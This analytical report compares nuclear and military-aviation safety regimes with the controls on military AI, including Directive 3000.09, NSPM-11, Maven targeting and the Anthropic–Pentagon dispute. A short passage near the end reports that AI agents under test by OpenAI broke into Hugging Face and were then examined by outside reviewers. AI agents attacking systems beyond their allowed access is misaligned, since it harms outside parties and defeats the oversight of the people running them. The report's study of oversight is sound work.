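The external review, published by the Department of Defense (2014), found that the nuclear forces were still doing their job but had no spare people or equipment left. Leaders called the nuclear mission their top priority, but crews lacked parts, qualified colleagues and decent buildings, which the review called a "say-do gap". Attention rose sharply after 2008 but soon waned. Commanders were demanding perfection even in trivial paperwork, which left less time for work that mattered to safety.

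Inspections help explain why excessive checks are so hard to remove. The Pentagon had already relaxed most of its rules on personnel reliability records, but Welch and Harvey met no commander who had told people to stop the extra work. Most commanders admitted they kept it up to protect themselves against inspectors.

The Navy had its own cheating case at a nuclear propulsion school in South Carolina, where sailors' careers depended on one exam. This makes it harder to blame the cheating at Malmstrom on anything peculiar to the Air Force, because both services had made people compete for promotion on tests meant to check their competence.

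The internal review reached similar conclusions. Together, the two reviews made more than 100 recommendations, according to the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet*. The Arms Control Association (2014) reported that Hagel blamed "a lack of sustained focus, attention, and resources" when he announced the results in November 2014.

The Associated Press later reported that the Air Force had not told these external reviewers about an accident that happened during their review. On 16 May 2014, a Minuteman III assigned to the missile wing at Warren Air Force Base failed a diagnostic test. The maintenance team chief then did something that the technical manual did not call for, and the mishap caused $1.8 million of damage to the missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Strike Command completes accident investigation*.

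### Closed, or shown to work?

Some of the external review's recommendations, such as providing adequate cold-weather clothing, were easy to check. The recommendation that commanders stop micromanaging is harder to check. An official can issue a memorandum on the subject and mark the recommendation closed, but only the behaviour of commanders over several years will show whether it worked.

Hagel assigned the Pentagon's cost-assessment office to evaluate progress (Jacobson and Bradley, 2014, *CAPE Creates Group Responsible for Evaluating Nuclear Enterprise*). GAO, which followed this work for Congress, reported in 2016 that the office had divided the reviews' proposals, plus some from Strategic Command, into 175 recommendations and 247 sub-recommendations. The office was collecting measures of progress as well as lists of completed tasks, which was a sound design. But in 2017 GAO found that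 officials had not set performance measures and milestones for some of the recommendations, and in 2020 it was still asking for better monitoring.

The Pentagon's inspector general recommended that officials record what they did about every nuclear deficiency identified in internal and external reports, but three senior offices failed to respond to the specifics of that recommendation (*Evaluation of DoD Nuclear Enterprise Governance*, 2016). Without such a record, an incoming official can't easily tell whether a problem is new or one that a predecessor claimed to have solved.

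Since the cheating at Malmstrom, the Air Force has graded the monthly tests pass or fail, which removes the reward for a perfect score. It could get better evidence of whether this has made officers more honest by comparing their classroom results with surprise tests in the launch centre. If the results differ widely, either the cheating has returned or the monthly tests measure the wrong thing.

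Evidence since then is limited. In November 2024, after an investigation, the Air Force removed Colonel Jeremy Russell, who commanded missile maintenance at Malmstrom. According to Task & Purpose, the Air Force gave no reason and did not indicate whether the removal concerned nuclear work, so it cannot be counted as a relapse. *Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation* (2024) also mentions the crash of a B-1B bomber in South Dakota that January. The accident report attributed the crash partly to an unhealthy culture that had let flying skills decline. The B-1B no longer carries nuclear weapons, but it has belonged to Global Strike Command since 2015, so having a dedicated command did not prevent that decline.

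The equipment is still old. GAO reported in September 2025 that the Air Force might have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050 because its replacement is late. But no second flight like the one from Minot had become public by October 2026. This fits the Board's view that the Air Force fixed the original fault, though outsiders might not learn of a smaller mistake caught in time.

### Submarine safety after Thresher

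One US Navy safety reform has lasted more than 60 years. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. The reactor shut down, and the crew could not force enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound and found 14% of them substandard. If the same share of the untested joints was substandard, the submarine had more than 400 such joints in total.

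The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, that year. It aims only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can surface if any gets in.

SUBSAFE begins with certification. For every part that matters to this aim, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", a measurement, test result or other record that someone else can verify. An experienced welder's assurance does not qualify. When a shipyard later opens a certified system, it has to document the work and prove the system sound again before the submarine can return to unrestricted diving. At Minot, by contrast, people accepted a colleague's word that a pylon was "good to go".

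The Navy audits each submarine before certifying it, and separately audits the shipyards, contractors and offices that do the work. Specialists from one organisation help audit others, which spreads knowledge and makes it harder for a yard to develop its own standards.

The programme also has an independent technical authority. A manager who must deliver a submarine on time and within budget cannot relax a technical requirement. Engineers outside that manager's control decide which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager chooses among them. A separate safety office checks the evidence. A similar authority could have helped the bomb crews in Europe, because an engineer with the power to accept the short bolts might have settled the matter in a day.

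Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After 1963 it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

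This is impressive, but the comparison flatters the programme. The early boats were primitive, and the losses include accidents during two world wars. Between 1945 and Thresher, the Navy lost only two other submarines, one after a battery explosion and fire and one in a collision. SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent either. That leaves one relevant loss in about 18 years. If such losses had continued at that rate, the Navy could have expected about 3.5 more in the 63 years since, and the chance of having none would have been:

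e⁻³·⁵ ≈ 0.03

This is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it seems, because a single accident is a poor guide to the underlying rate. If the true rate was one loss in 60 years, the chance of having none would be about 35% even if SUBSAFE did nothing. The Navy also improved its designs and training, and it began the programme just after a disaster, when some improvement was likely anyway. Britain's Royal Navy has not lost a submarine at sea since the Affray in 1951, a run that began before SUBSAFE existed.

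The better argument for SUBSAFE is that it deals directly with what probably sank Thresher. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the boat home.

Certificates can still be false. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state, falsified strength test results for at least 240 steel castings for Navy submarines, around half of those the foundry produced for submarines. She pleaded guilty in 2021. Audits did not catch the fraud during that time, so even a programme built on verifiable evidence depends on someone occasionally repeating the tests.

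### Britain's Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave wanted a strong, independent regulator for British military flying after the Nimrod fire. The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010. The MAA became responsible for writing the rules, certifying aircraft, approving contractors and auditing flying units, work that the ministry had scattered among several organisations.

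The most important change was the system of **duty holders**. These are named officers, from the commander of a base or force up to the head of the service, who personally answer for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. A duty holder who finds a risk too high must reduce it, refer it to someone more senior or stop the flying. The ministry also now expects units to update safety cases as they learn more about an aircraft, because the Nimrod's safety case had been a paperwork exercise.

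At first the Military Aviation Authority also housed the accident investigators. In 2015 the ministry placed it under a new Defence Safety Authority, which has a separate branch for investigations. This was an improvement, because an investigator may need to criticise the regulator. But the regulator and the investigation branch still report to the same head, inside the ministry whose aircraft they examine.

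Two cases give a mixed picture of how well the system works. In July 2012 two RAF Tornados collided over the Moray Firth in Scotland, killing three of the four crew. The MAA's inquiry criticised the long delay in fitting a collision warning system, which the RAF had been discussing since the 1990s. The inquiry was frank, but after two years the new regime had still not got a known risk fixed.

In April 2014 the RAF stopped flying its air cadets' gliders because it could no longer be sure that they were airworthy. Most cadets had no gliding for at least two years, and the RAF eventually retired one of the two types. Before the Nimrod fire, people had assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe. This time the RAF grounded a fleet because its records were poor, without waiting for an accident. But the records had become that poor even though the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) had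 been operating for four years.

The Defence Safety Authority has repeatedly warned in its annual reports that the ministry is short of qualified engineers and safety staff. This is a serious weakness because duty holders depend on specialists to explain the risk. Nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents the MAA has prevented. British forces have not lost another large aircraft to a fire like XV230's, but such losses were already so rare that 16 years without one is only weak evidence that the MAA has made a difference.

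The MAA also has little protection from a minister who wants to weaken it, because it is part of the ministry, which provides its money and staff. An act of Parliament might help, but Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre even though US law required the Pentagon to operate it.

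## Which of these controls military AI has, and which it lacks

Armed forces already have rules for AI. The most detailed American ones cover weapons that can choose their own targets and, like nuclear rules, require senior approval and realistic testing. Far fewer rules cover software that helps people choose targets, such as the Maven system that US planners used before the Minab strike.

### The rules in force in December 2026

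The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

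This phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The revision added neither rule. In 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If so, the department could change that practice without violating its own directive.

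The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon, so software that ranks targets on a headquarters screen may fall outside it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not bind the CIA.

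Two documents changed the wider policy in 2026. In January the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, puts speed first. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its guidance. That guidance had banned some uses of AI by agencies and required safeguards for other risky ones. The new memorandum also gave the defense secretary 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. No update had been made public by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

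A short provision in the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The guidance under Memorandum 25 went further and barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to *informing* such a decision, which would include judging whether a missile warning is real. The officers who recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were doing that work, and the statute does not clearly protect it. Classified orders may still protect it, but the guidance's public prohibition appears to have lapsed in June.

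Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, including decision-support software, so it is broader than the American directive.

International texts on military AI have been voluntary so far. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain. It also passed a resolution on autonomous weapons that month, with only three states voting against it. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on autonomous weapons again in November 2025, the United States joined the opponents. The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have also produced declarations. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

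| Text | Whom it binds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | All states | Requires feasible precautions, but has no rule specific to AI |
| US defence act for 2025 | US government | States a policy on nuclear use without a penalty |
| NSPM-11 | US agencies | Gives nobody a right to sue |
| Directive 3000.09 | US Defense Department | Covers weapons only, and a deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
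| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | US Defense Department | Mostly sets goals for faster adoption |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | Nobody since June 2026 | Rescinded |
| JSP 936 | British Ministry of Defence | An internal rule that the ministry can rewrite |
| UN resolutions and REAIM declarations | Nobody | Political commitments |

### Who has to answer for the system

At a US bomber base, one named officer is accountable for the accuracy of the warhead records. By contrast, Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

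Some weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery or an Aegis cruiser in automatic mode would probably be exempt. A crew facing a missile has very little time, which is a good reason for the exemption, but these kinds of systems have fired on friendly aircraft by mistake. Exempt weapons must still go through realistic testing.

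The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to announce one. Human Rights Watch asked for transparent reviews and limited waivers.

Sometimes the only difference between an autonomous weapon and a semi-autonomous one is a rule about how it is used. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly find, track and attack a target by itself, but an operator makes the final decision, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If crews in a hurry stopped making that decision, the drone would look the same from outside, just as a missile at Minot looked the same with the wrong payload. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon in this way without approval, but enforcing it would depend on somebody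 noticing the change.

Responsibility becomes vaguer once a system is fielded. NSPM-11 lists "accountability" as one of its four pillars and holds commanders and agency heads responsible "at every level of command". But the obligations under that heading concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not the accuracy of a strike abroad. Britain has a role closer to its aviation duty holders, since JSP 936 requires the main parts of the Ministry of Defence to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.

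In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. This would make a senior officer responsible for autonomous weapons, as Global Strike Command did for the Air Force's nuclear mission. But the new command's approved mission, to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", does not mention safety. The command may also struggle to get the powers Hegseth wants, because support in Congress is weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

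### Checking the data and the project

Officers count nuclear weapons "blind", without seeing the database records, so that they don't know what number to expect. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires a weaker check. Relevant staff must be able to audit a weapon's data sources, and senior reviewers must confirm before fielding that somebody will monitor changes in its inputs. No published US rule requires anyone to re-verify an old target record before software ranks it.

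The Pentagon is stricter about computer code. An instruction that took effect on 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review any change that affects safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar rule for targets would treat each record as unverified until someone compared it with recent evidence.

It could also apply to intelligence that AI helps to write. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for investigations into Minab and into an interdiction operation that the military reportedly aborted because of false AI-generated information. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* says the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

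Nuclear units also face inspectors from outside their own service. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps projects follow the department's AI principles, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department was reporting 378 uses of AI at the time. A council for sharing problems between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026.

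Even with a full staff, the division would have had limited power. It promotes six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, but these are not rules, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department.

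In the Navy's submarine safety programme, independent engineers can refuse to accept a design or repair. The closest equivalent for AI weapons is the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the weapons meet the standard. Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half in May 2025. A Senate bill would also give a new robotics command its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would be created to field robots quickly, and it would also help decide whether they were ready.

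### Testing, and approval before the tests are complete

Directive 3000.09 covers testing better than any other control. It requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. When the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithm, mission, environment or targets change substantially, but this review depends on the service recognising that the change is substantial and resubmitting the weapon.

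A realistic test of decision-support software would include the whole targeting staff, many targets, a short deadline and some outdated records. The rules for weapons do not clearly require such a test. A House defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that materially influences planning or target development, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus.

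The Pentagon is moving towards quicker approval of defences against drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must give interim approval when testing points to a low or manageable risk, and should finish legal reviews of weapons within 10 days. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

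Some of this is sensible, because a second review using the same evidence may add little. The drone memorandum also says that delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. But it requires a signed explanation from an official who rejects a request, which gives an official with doubts a reason to approve. In nuclear custody, the person who accepts the weapon signs for it, and so has a reason to look at it first.

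### Who can stop it

A nuclear bomber's weapons have coded locks, and on an aircraft carrier even a junior sailor can abort a landing. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for switching off an autonomous weapon's functions. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from the operator.

Stopping one weapon is easier than suspending a system that many headquarters use. The RAF grounded its cadets' gliders when it could no longer be sure they were airworthy. Hudson found no comparable American rule for suspending an AI targeting system after grave civilian harm. He proposes that credible evidence of such harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending systems when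 their safety or legality is in doubt.

Hudson's proposal has drawbacks in wartime. By the count he cites, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and an enemy could fabricate evidence to force a suspension. A narrower rule might largely avoid these drawbacks. After Minab, for example, commanders could have kept using Maven but suspended strikes on buildings whose records nobody had checked in the past year.

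### Finding out what went wrong

Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct an accident even when the crew are dead. For an AI-assisted strike, a useful record would include the model version, the age of the data, what appeared on the screen, and how long the user looked at it. It could show whether Centcom's staff received warnings about old intelligence before Minab. The September software instruction requires developers to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to build software, but those records do not show what happened during an operation.

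Even with a log, investigators may not be able to tell why the model made a recommendation. Military Times reported that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in a statistical AI system's inputs can produce very different results, and that complex systems can be hard to audit afterwards. Investigators might learn more by rerunning the same model on the same data and changing one item at a time. They can do this only if the vendor or the military has kept that version of the model.

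The nuclear forces use code words for mishaps and set deadlines for reporting failed inspections. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but its public text does not require anyone to carry it out. In its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties, the Pentagon does not have to state whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said at the hearing that it should. This reform would be easy, but it would miss errors that somebody caught before a strike, which are probably more common and which the military could learn from without anyone dying.

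The Pentagon's inspector general, GAO and Congress can investigate military AI, but no standing body investigates its accidents the way the NTSB investigates those in civil aviation. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said at the hearing that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers.

The AI company OpenAI allowed a faster outside review in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident alongside OpenAI's own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The Pentagon let Centcom review the investigation of Centcom's own strike on Minab, and had published none of it more than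 seven months later. The review of OpenAI was still weaker than an NTSB investigation, because neither group could compel the company to hand over evidence. A report on targeting would also contain more secrets, but that is a better reason to redact it than to withhold it.

### The case for speed

Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. Alignment here means how closely a system does what people intend. NSPM-11 says that competitors are already deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can choose and attack targets when jamming cuts its radio link, which a drone that needs an operator's approval could not do.

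Delay can also kill a force's own troops. The unit at Port Shuaiba reportedly never received the extra protection it had asked for. Nobody has shown that slow approval was the reason, so a quicker process might not have helped, but a commander would understandably prefer an imperfect defence to none.

The Pentagon also expects the human role to shrink. Its unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. It acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that require clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

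Critics reply that a person who formally approves a strike may have little control over it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Her doubt is supported by the research on automation bias, in which even trained pilots missed many failures that their equipment did not report. Mysyshyn wanted operators tested under realistic time pressure to see whether they can interrupt a system.

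Some critics also dispute that oversight slows the military down. The Pentagon introduced its responsible-AI policy partly to speed adoption, on the theory that troops will use a system sooner if they have reason to trust it. The theory is plausible, but GAO's report does not measure whether projects that followed the tenets reached troops faster.

The argument for speed is strongest for an incoming drone, when waiting even a minute may decide the outcome. It is much weaker for a strike on a building. The school in Minab had been there for years, and the shortage of time came mostly from the campaign's schedule. If a rule treats every delay as a danger, commanders lose the distinction between these two cases.

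### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

**Models change.** Engineers can test a warhead design and then maintain it for decades, while the vendor of an AI model may replace it within months. The Pentagon's January strategy aims to have the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. By the 3/N rule, showing that an error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. In 30 days, a team would have to run 100 trials a day:

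3,000 ÷ 30 = 100

A computer can easily run that many trials if the correct answers are already known. Trials with a full targeting staff would take far longer, and an update to the system could make their results out of date. While a serial number reliably identifies a warhead, an AI product's name may not show which version is running or how it behaves.

**Copies fail together.** Suppose that 50 headquarters each have a one-in-50 chance of misreading a certain kind of building. If they use 50 unrelated systems, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is:

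1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If 50 headquarters each have an independent 2% chance of making a mistake, one will make it on average, but the others will mostly get it right, and somebody may notice the disagreement. If all 50 use the same model with the same data, there is a 98% chance that none makes the mistake and a 2% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is one in both cases, so both arrangements get the same accuracy score. The shared model will look safer on most days, but when it is wrong, a second headquarters will confirm the first one's mistake. An advantage of the shared model is that a single correction can fix every copy.

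**Small errors are common enough to study.** Armed forces cannot learn much about nuclear detonations by trial and error, but AI targeting software produces thousands of recommendations, and investigators can later check many of them against what was really there. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked at the September hearing how extensively the Pentagon was doing this for its strikes. These checks would show how often the software is wrong, which no public source establishes for Maven. The Pentagon could also check recommendations that commanders rejected or never used, to find mistakes before they hurt anyone.

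**Vendors run part of the system.** The US government owns its nuclear weapons and controls their designs. But AI companies often know more than the military about how their models work, and an Army investigator generally cannot compel them to testify. NSPM-11 addresses part of this problem by directing agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help prevent an unannounced update in the middle of a campaign. But if it also makes it harder for a company to withdraw an unsafe model, the decision to stop using the model will depend more on the military, which may be under pressure to continue.

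### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, fell out with the Pentagon in February 2026 over who sets the limits on the model's use. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported most military uses of Claude but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to control them. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on the problem.

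The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want illegal surveillance or autonomous weapons without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. The January strategy had already called for contracts that permit any lawful use.

A "lawful use" standard would not have excluded the use Anthropic objected to, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the department can rewrite the directive. Parnell was describing what the Pentagon wanted at the time, but Anthropic wanted a limit that would last even if that changed.

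When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the action against it in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. In June, NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower. It applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated" conduct at odds with the policy, and it allows exceptions of up to a year.

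The Pentagon has a good argument about authority, since voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a supplier, and troops need to know that their equipment will work. Anthropic denied in court that it could switch off or alter a model already running on military systems. Its stronger argument was about reliability, because a manufacturer may know about weaknesses its customer has not yet discovered.

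Nuclear practice suggests a compromise. Each year, the directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories must give the government their own assessment of whether the warheads are safe and reliable, but they cannot forbid a president to use one. AI vendors could have a similar duty to report what their models cannot safely do, with protection against losing a contract for saying so. Officials could still overrule a warning, but they would do so knowingly, and a later inquiry could identify who did.
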